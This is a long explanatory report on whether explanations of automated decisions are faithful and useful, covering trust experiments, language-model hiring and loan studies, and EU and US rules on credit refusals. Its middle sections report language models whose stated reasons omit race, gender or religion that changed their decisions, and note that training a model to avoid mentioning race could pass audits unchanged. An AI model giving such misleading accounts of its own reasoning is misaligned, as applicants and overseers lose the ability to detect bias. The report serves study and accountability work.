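| Large favour | 24% (of 25) | 24% (of 25) | 42% (of 24) |

The experiment measured compliance, which is closer to agreement than to reported trust. The empty reason had no effect when the favour was large (second row). Langer and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people start to pay attention once a request inconveniences them. The result contradicts the common retelling of the experiment as proof that almost any reason will do.

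Even the first row is weak evidence. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the 33-point difference for small favours has a standard error of 14 points, and notes that it is one of many comparisons the researchers could have made. For small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised compliance from 37.5 to 50 per cent, with a standard error of 11 points. An attempt to repeat the result failed. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, found in three more experiments at copying machines that people did respond to the content of the reason, complying less with "I don't want to wait" than with "I feel really sick". Folkes used different wording, so this was not an exact repetition. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

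If Langer's theory is right, refused applicants should read the reasons carefully because a refusal matters a great deal to them, and an empty letter should not satisfy them. The theory gives less reason to expect such care from a compliance officer who approves two hundred of these letters a week.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations increase trust in an algorithm. They asked 30 people with a background in computing to plan meals for a fictional person using a nutrition app. One group saw no explanations, one saw real explanations, and one saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Both groups that saw explanations reported more trust than the group that saw none, and their typical answers were similar.

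The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people without explanations chose it, but four of the ten with empty explanations did, as did four of the ten with real ones. Eiband and colleagues did not test these results statistically because the groups were so small. A difference of four to none would come up by chance about one time in eleven. One of the "empty" explanations also included a claim about quality, that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people with empty explanations who chose the salad said they wanted the best result.

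A larger experiment found that people were equally satisfied with empty and useful explanations, even though only the useful ones taught them much. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for various couples and individuals to claim an American state pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group received empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which added nothing to the answer already on the screen. A third group received only the correct answers.

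In the unaided test that followed, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was also almost unrelated to how well a person did. A provider that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore replace useful ones with empty ones and see no change in satisfaction.

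That experiment measured satisfaction and learning, not trust. It also found that people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice session than people given none, which counts against the idea that empty explanations are effective. The earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues review are also mixed. In a 2021 experiment by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a person, but not when they seemed to come from a machine. But Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did.

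### When readers notice that something is wrong

Bad explanations sometimes reduce trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones, then sort them again with a classifier's advice. The classifiers were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Some participants saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier, some saw highlights on random words, and some saw no explanation.

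Papenmeier and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy mattered most to people's trust in it. Only random highlighting reduced trust in the middling classifier, but both random and faithful highlighting reduced trust in the best one. Faithful explanations did not persuade people to trust the worst classifier. The researchers measured reported trust with a questionnaire. They also counted how often people changed a correct answer to match the classifier's wrong one, or rejected its wrong answer in favour of the correct one. This second measure comes close to warranted trust. The two measures did not match, so the questionnaire was a poor guide to how people behaved.

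Almost anyone can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so they can see when a classifier is wrong or a highlighted word is irrelevant. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 participants used an unreliable system for a task they could hardly assess for themselves. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported more trust than those who saw only the predictions. This contrast suggests that what readers can check for themselves matters more than how suspicious they are. A refused loan applicant cannot easily check whether people with similar finances repay their loans.

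The pattern has exceptions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, which is not easy to verify. They gave some participants plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions. Participants tended to stick to their own intuition, and fewer of those given the unfaithful explanations followed the AI. Perhaps having their own opinion, even a wrong one, is enough for people to resist such explanations.

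Unfaithful explanations fail in these cases because the reader has another source of knowledge. A faithful explanation might also help by making bias visible. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested this with 818 people and a loan model that approved 24 per cent of men but 1.4 per cent of women. Participants saw seven applications, including one from a man and one from a woman that were otherwise identical but received different recommendations. Groups of about 75 people saw the explanations as different kinds of chart, including those produced by LIME and SHAP.

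People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a modest correlation of −0.28), because they noticed more bias. Controlled comparisons supported this interpretation. When Kaufman and colleagues replaced the biased model with a fairer one and kept the same style of chart, reported trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations, as it should. But making the chart more complicated, without changing the model, also raised trust by 0.20 standard deviations, with almost no loss of understanding. A provider that wants people's trust would find it much easier to redesign a chart than to correct a model.

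People who notice bias may also not act on it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on small loans that gave people a model biased against women and measured how fair they thought it was and how often they accepted its decisions. One version of the model used gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university and marked down people who had attended women's colleges. The explanations showed how much each input had contributed to a decision.

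With these explanations, people recognised the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases they accepted more of the model's biased decisions than people without explanations did, so their own decisions became less fair. People can report that a model is unfair and still follow it. This extends the bail result, because the explanation about universities was an ordinary feature attribution with nothing removed, and readers still failed to connect the university with gender.

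Telling people more about the model as a whole worked better. Goyal and colleagues told some participants that the model favoured men and explained which universities were associated with women. These participants then recognised the indirect bias more often and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. They needed to know how the model treated groups, which an explanation of a single decision does not normally include.

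The evidence from medicine on warranted trust is more encouraging, but also mixed. Heat maps improved warranted trust in the chest X-ray study, perhaps because radiologists, like the people sorting tweets, can check the answer for themselves. Hatherley and colleagues also cite two 2023 studies, one by Vasconcelos and others in which explanations reduced overreliance in some cases, and one by Vered and others in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to defer to the machine.

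### Judging other people's cases

None of these experiments followed people whom a real lender or employer had turned down. Most participants were volunteers recruited online who spent a short time on invented decisions, and the law students knew their answers wouldn't send anyone to jail. People with little at stake may read less carefully, which would make misleading explanations look more persuasive than they are.

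Someone subject to a decision also has a personal interest in the result. In the loan experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people trusted the model more when they thought it would lend to them, or would be right not to. The difference was 1.26 standard deviations, several times the effect of any change to the charts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that someone who has just received an undeserved refusal starts out much more sceptical than a volunteer looking at a stranger's application.

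Being the subject of a decision does not always make people sceptical, though. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, showed people an algorithm that supposedly assessed the emotions in their own writing, and found them prone to trust it far too much. Little depended on that assessment. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment closer to a real refusal, in which researchers told online workers that an algorithm had examined their work history and that they had passed or failed a qualification test. A systematic review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), found only tentative evidence that explanations make automated decisions seem fairer.

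The experiments are a better guide to people who review others' cases, such as auditors, regulators and managers who approve models. Like the participants, they have no personal interest in the result and may see several decisions at once. Reviewers have more training and time than online volunteers, but the law students were not novices either, and most of those who saw an explanation that didn't mention race or gender accepted it.

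Applicants are less able than the participants to notice a problem. The people who noticed something odd about the bar exam model had seen eight of its predictions. An applicant sees only the one in their own letter, so they cannot find a pattern even if they are highly suspicious.

A lender could study real applicants by randomly sending them one of two versions of its refusal letter and counting the appeals. Suppose the version with more charts reduces appeals from 120 to 60 per thousand refusals. The lender might report that customers now accept its decisions, but the drop shows only that more of them agree, not that the decisions are right. If 40 of the 120 appeals succeed with the original letter and only 10 of the 60 succeed with the new one, then for every thousand refusals the new letter discourages 30 people who would have won.

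## Explanations written by language models

The lender in that example had to write both versions of its letter in advance. With a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, a lender can send every applicant a different letter. The language model may only write up a decision that a credit model or a set of rules has already made, or it may read the application, make the decision and supply the reasons.

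LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from a model's outputs, so even a misleading attribution depends on something the model did. A language model gives reasons by generating more text, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the decision, and unrelated reasons can read just as well as accurate ones.

### Reasoning traces, summaries and justifications

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model produces each word based on the words before it, but it doesn't do so reliably. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests by Lanham and colleagues of whether answers depend on the trace. The degree of dependence varied by task, and larger models' answers often depended on the trace less.

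Users often see only a summary of the trace, and a summary can leave out information that was in the trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what appear to be summaries.

A justification is written after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer. The model that gave the answer may write it, or a different model that is given only the question and the answer. A lender's refusal letter is normally a justification, even if the lender has a trace on file.

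### Changing one input

The usual test of faithfulness adds a step to the test for discrimination that Doshi-Velez and colleagues described. The researcher changes one thing in an application and, if the decision changes, also checks whether the stated reasons mention that thing.

Suppose that a bank submits each of 1,000 applications to a language model twice, once with a man's first name and once with a woman's. The decision is the same for 940 applications. Of the other 60, 45 are approved only with the woman's name and 15 only with the man's, so women get 3 percentage points more approvals. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but chance alone would produce such a lopsided split only about once in 7,000 trials. If the model's stated reasons mention sex in only 6 of the 60 cases, they usually leave out something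 that affects its decisions. The test can't show which of the 60 decisions changed because of the name and which changed by chance, so it is better evidence about the model than about the explanation sent to any one applicant.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this test on hiring. They gave language models real résumés, varied the candidates' apparent race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple instructions, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points for four models that anyone can download. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps rose to as much as 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

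Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasons for keywords and had another language model review them, but neither check found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached a different decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged either one. Chance may explain a few of the 63 changes, but it is a poor explanation for the gap of 10 to 11 points in that experiment.

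Researchers who run such a test find only the influences they think to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might matter, such as a formal tone. The system then produces versions of each application with and without the attribute, and another language model checks whether the reasons mention the attribute. An attribute counts as unmentioned if the reasons cite it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases in which the decision changed.

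They tested seven models on interviews, loans and university admissions. These are some of the unmentioned influences they found using 2,500 synthetic loan applications:

| Model | Who got more approvals | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minorities | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | People with good English | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | People who wrote formally | 4.4 |
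| Claude Sonnet 4 | Religious minorities | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Women | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Women | 1.7 |

Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Its explanation for the refusal was that the applicant had too much debt for their income, while its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debt. When religion changed this model's decision, its explanation mentioned religion only 12.4 per cent of the time.

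A language model that rewrites an application to sound more formal may change other things too, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 per cent of the proposed attributes for reasons like this. When they tested the method on a model they had told to secretly favour certain applicants, the method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences.

Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, was an exception because it often discussed race openly. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 per cent of its responses to unaltered applications, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it would note an applicant's background and add that this was irrelevant. A compliance officer who searched the reasons for mentions of race would flag Grok and pass GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 favoured candidates with Black-sounding names by about 3 points in the hiring test. A developer could pass this check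 by training a model not to mention race. This would be an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because it would make the reasons less informative without changing the decisions.

### Reasons from a fixed list

American mortgage lenders report their reasons for refusal using nine standard codes, such as "credit history", "collateral" and "other". In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had language models choose from the same codes. The researchers used 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Four small models assessed each application twice, once with data about the actual neighbourhood and once with data about a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area. The two neighbourhoods had similar but not identical incomes, and the applicant's own finances stayed the same.

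Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of the original applications but only 34.0 per cent of the versions with a white neighbourhood. The effect ran in the opposite direction in the hiring and loan experiments, which used different models and mostly signalled race through names, so a lender can't assume it knows which group its own model favours.

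None of the nine codes refers to the neighbourhood, so the models could have disclosed its influence only by choosing "other". Yet the codes chosen by the fourth model, Mistral-7B, revealed a difference that its decisions did not. It refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the version with the minority neighbourhood. This difference was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

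An applicant given an extra reason has one more thing to fix before reapplying. The effect was modest, though. In the combination with the largest gap for Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 2.46 and 2.27 reasons, a difference of about one reason for every five applicants.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood or to avoid discrimination. These instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps, and they widened the disparity in the use of "other", which gives an applicant almost nothing to contest. The four models are small, and larger ones may respond better to instructions, though instructions were also unreliable in Karvonen and Marks's tests, which included leading commercial models.

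### True reasons that are not enough

A language model that only explains someone else's decision can also mislead by leaving things out. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested this with rules for food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets of more than $100,000 and owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The language model Gemma-4-12B wrote an explanation that mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets below the limit and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

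Arunkumar V compared 20 models on refusals like this one, most of which had several independent reasons. In 37 per cent of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, no change to the facts cited could have reversed the decision, so the person would have been left without a remedy. Checking whether the reasons were correct identified these explanations no better than chance, because it did not test whether acting on them would work. A strong language model could identify them when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work.

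The best commercial models did much better. In 92 to 99 per cent of these refusals, their explanations cited enough facts that some change to them would reverse the decision. Most of the stronger models still fell below 80 per cent when there were four or more independent reasons for refusal. Some failures occurred because the instructions asked for two to four sentences. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all the downloadable models except those already doing well. A lender that wants short letters will therefore get less complete ones, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

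The stated reason for a refusal is often that something, such as a document, is missing, which is easy to test by supplying it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small language models and quiz questions. Each possible answer came with a short profile, and the models named a fact as missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact. When the fact was missing, adding it changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but this difference was statistically reliable in only one of three versions of the experiment. Quiz questions are very different from loan applications, but a lender could easily run the same test on its own refusals.

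### What stated reasons do reveal

An explanation that leaves out race may still convey a good deal about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much. They showed a second language model a decision by the first and asked it to predict the first model's decision in a similar case, with and without the stated reasons. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons provide:

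(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the reasons and 79 per cent with them, the score is 30 per cent, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points it could have gained. Scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease and income.

Most of that benefit did not require a model to have special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's reasons with those of another company's model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 family and from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family. The other model's reasons thus provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because models often decide on grounds anyone would expect. The remaining tenth is evidence that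 models have some access to their own reasons.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. It swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women.

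That example involved gender, but in the data on income, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in race or sex. This is compatible with the results on hiring and loans because the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found changed approval rates by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Someone who knows that a model gives weight to debt can predict most of its loan decisions and still miss the few that depend on the applicant's sex. Stated reasons can therefore be a fair guide to what a model usually does, but they are poor evidence that a forbidden factor played no part.

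### Whether readers can spot a wrong answer

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The questions were hard enough that few participants could check the answers themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material. Everyone judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

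| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Answer and one-sided justification | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right. The table supports this for right answers, but for wrong ones the trace made no difference and the one-sided justification raised acceptance by only four points. Palod and colleagues also write that traces and justifications significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was highest in the group without an explanation, at 47.3 per cent, compared with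 41.9 per cent for traces and 43.9 per cent for one-sided justifications.

Their statistical tests compare every group with the one that saw both sides, so they don't test whether a trace or a one-sided justification is worse than no explanation. For wrong answers, the only significant difference is that people accepted more of them when shown a one-sided justification than when shown both sides (*p* = 0.017). A strict correction for four comparisons would raise that figure to 0.068, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The seven-point difference between showing both sides and showing no explanation could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.156).

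Overall, people who saw arguments on both sides judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 53.1 per cent for people who saw no explanation (*p* = 0.032 before any correction). But people who saw the trace did just as well as those who saw the arguments. Arguments on both sides look promising, but establishing that they protect people from wrong answers would take a larger experiment.

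Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the material they saw had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. For one-sided justifications, 83 per cent of the responses were positive, compared with 56.5 per cent for traces. Yet the justifications were the least able to be faithful, because a different language model had written them. It had received only the question and the answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, so it had no information about how the first model had reached it.

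A larger experiment also found that people who relied on explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation supporting it. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and the explanations for those thirty were designed to be persuasive. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and indicated what they based the rating on.

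People based their rating on the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases. In those cases, the average rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not significant. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

People who relied on prior knowledge did better than people who relied on the explanation because they trusted right answers much more. They trusted wrong answers almost as much (4.47 against 4.53). Participants sorted themselves into the two groups, which weakens the comparison. Someone who recognised an error would probably have given their own knowledge as the basis for the rating, so the explanation group would be missing the errors people noticed. Trust in wrong answers was also about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

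Accurate information about an answer's weaknesses can help people choose between answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked crowd workers which of two AI answers to a search query they trusted more. They then added accurate notes about each answer, for example that it had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Only 21 people took part, and the notes nearly revealed which answer to pick.

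In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the arguments against an answer were much less specific. A language model wrote them for every answer, including the right ones, and in one example it merely listed mistakes that someone solving the problem might have made. If a regulator required lenders to give both sides, each lender would write the case against its own refusals and could satisfy the rule with arguments as weak as these.

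### From exam questions to refusals

An exam question has a right answer, and an explanation that shows the working gives the reader a way to check it. A refusal letter lists what the decision supposedly depended on, which the reader can't confirm by following the argument. No one finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, either. The experiments also used far more wrong answers than a lender would knowingly tolerate. If refused applicants start out more sceptical than the participants did, they will be more likely to challenge both wrong and right refusals.

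The participants most like refused applicants are probably those who told Palod and colleagues that they could not solve a problem. On those problems, people judged 46.7 per cent of answers correctly without an explanation, 51.2 per cent with a one-sided justification, 56.7 per cent with arguments on both sides and 58.9 per cent with the trace. These subgroups are small, but arguments on both sides showed no advantage over a trace for people who depend entirely on the AI. The one-sided justification, which most resembles a refusal letter, helped least of the three explanations.

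Applicants have one advantage over people judging exam answers because they know their own circumstances. Someone with ten years in the same job will notice a letter that blames a short time in the job. This knowledge helps applicants spot false statements about themselves, but not omissions. The applicant whom Claude Sonnet 4 refused, citing their debts, could have checked every figure and found it correct. The researchers found the influence of religion only by resubmitting the same application with one sentence changed.

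## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A refused applicant can't resubmit the same application with one sentence changed to see what happens, so what they find out depends largely on what the law makes the lender tell them. Four laws are especially important for credit decisions. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the new Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. The United States has the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the federal rules in Regulation B put into practice.

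| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What the explanation must contain | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the automated decision | The decision subject, on request | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", in plain language | Data protection authorities, courts |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | A "clear and comprehensible" explanation of the credit assessment | National credit regulators, courts |
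| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system | A person whom the decision harms, on request | "Clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | National AI authorities, courts |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific main reasons, accurately described | Federal and state regulators, courts |

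Only the American rules expressly require the reasons to be accurate. In Europe, the requirement that an explanation be accurate comes mainly from a 2025 judgment.

### Credit scores under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A provider that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to information about how the decision was made.

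Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency instead of calculating their own. This could have left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency hadn't refused the loan. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The agency then owes the applicant an explanation.

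### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency sent CK a score, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that this was not enough. The agency provided nothing more, yet the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had complied.

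CK took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, which saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score the agency had sent her indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert told the court that CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different entries received the same value. The expert added that the agency should also give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. This is close to a fidelity test, since a true formula should also reproduce the other scores.

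In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union required less than the expert had proposed. It held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the provider used, and a provider can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

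The Court based these requirements on the purpose of the explanation. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly use their right to contest it. European law therefore requires explanations mainly so that people can contest decisions, and any help with recourse is incidental.

One of the Court's suggestions would nevertheless serve both purposes. It said that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in a person's data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The toy lender might therefore tell its applicant that 12,000 more income would have been enough. The Court did not say which changes a provider has to mention, so the lender could still choose among its three counterfactuals. But it would have to make clear which personal data it had used, including group membership. If it had used a northern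 address in place of group membership, it would have to list only the address.

A truthful list of inputs can also be evidence that the lender broke the law. If the groups in the toy example were ethnic groups, Article 22(4) would prohibit the lender from using them without explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The lender would then have a stronger reason to omit group membership than any other input, even though it is the input a court would most want to know about.

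The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must contain enough information for the recipient to check that it is true. The Court of Justice did not include this requirement in its answer. For the contradiction in CK's case, it said that she could request the credit profile that had actually led to the refusal, and that the agency would have to explain why this profile differed from the result it had sent her. Someone whose explanation was false but consistent with the refusal would not know to ask for either.

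Providers can still claim trade secrecy, but they can't decide the claim themselves. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found Austria's law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever that would reveal a business secret. Authorities can also demand any information they need for an investigation. An authority or court can therefore compare an explanation with the model, but this usually happens only after a complaint or a claim of secrecy. A provider that wants to avoid this check may send a short, plausible explanation and not claim secrecy.

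The ruling favours explanations that are easy to read over ones that are easy to check. An expert can test a formula but not a paragraph about income and job stability. The Court objected only to sending a formula by itself, so a provider could attach one to a readable letter, but few will volunteer it if they regard the formula as valuable.

Enforcement can also be slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian court decision in CK's favour and the ruling by the Court of Justice. Later cases may go faster. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

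### Newer European rights

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the provision covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation, a chance to express their view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and how it affected the decision.

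The legal scholar Łukasz Górski, whose work SmarterArticles discusses, notes that the GDPR right applies only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing, while the directive applies whenever automated processing is "involved". A bank that has an employee approve every refusal might therefore avoid the duty under the GDPR but not the one under the directive. In France, the new right also covers systems that apply fixed rules or thresholds, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the result, although the review may end in another refusal.

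The AI Act imposes duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, distinguish three layers of duties for high-risk systems, which include those for credit scoring and recruitment:

- The developer must write technical documentation that covers the system's design, logic and performance.
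- The developer must also give users instructions, including how to interpret the system's outputs.
- Under Article 86, an organisation that bases a decision on the system's output must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected.

Article 86 applies even if a human makes the final decision, but only where no other EU law provides the same right. It therefore probably matters more to job applicants than to people refused consumer credit. An employer could describe the system's role truthfully without revealing much: "The system gave you a score, which our recruiter took into account." The applicant would then have to rely on the explanation of the "main elements of the decision" for anything specific.

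Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to use the right should check the amended timetable.

### Specific reasons in American law

The American duty is older and applies whether a human or a computer made the decision. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to cite internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered and may not leave out any that was a main reason for the refusal.

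The commentary sets a lower standard for how useful the reasons must be. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Our applicant could receive a letter listing "income" and "length of employment" without learning how much of either the lender required.

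Regulation B lets the lender choose how to identify the main reasons in a scoring system. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Suppose that people who only just qualify for a loan from the toy lender have an average income of 43 and 2.5 years in the job, and that three-quarters of them belong to the favoured group. Their average score is 43 + 10 + 9 = 62.

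| Comparison group | Income | Years in job | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −10 | −8 | −6 | −24 |
| Applicants who narrowly passed | −3 | −2 | −9 | −14 |

The first method ranks income as the main reason and group membership last, while the second ranks group membership first. If the letter has room for two reasons, it will mention group membership only under the second method. A lender can't legally use race or sex to score applicants, but it faces the same choice of method with any lawful factor it would prefer not to mention.

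The commentary also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these two. A lender that uses LIME or a counterfactual program would have to show that its results meet this standard. It can't assume they do, because explanation methods often rank the same inputs differently.

### The status of American guidance

The CFPB had published two circulars about applying these rules to complex models. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the 2022 circular stated that lenders still have notice duties when they use complex algorithms. The sample forms that accompany Regulation B list about two dozen common reasons with boxes to tick. The second circular, which the CFPB released in September 2023 and later published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), addressed whether lenders could rely on these forms when none of the listed reasons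 was accurate.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025. The 2023 circular may also have been withdrawn, because the WBK Firm's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists "multiple guidance items" on refusals by AI and complex credit models among that month's withdrawals. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) quotes the CFPB as saying that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that its staff should not enforce or rely on the guidance during the review.

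The duties are unchanged, because the circulars only interpreted them. Regulation B already provides that a lender whose real reasons are not on the sample form does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". But lenders have lost a clear warning from the agency most likely to enforce this rule. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advises that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue to shape what is expected of companies.

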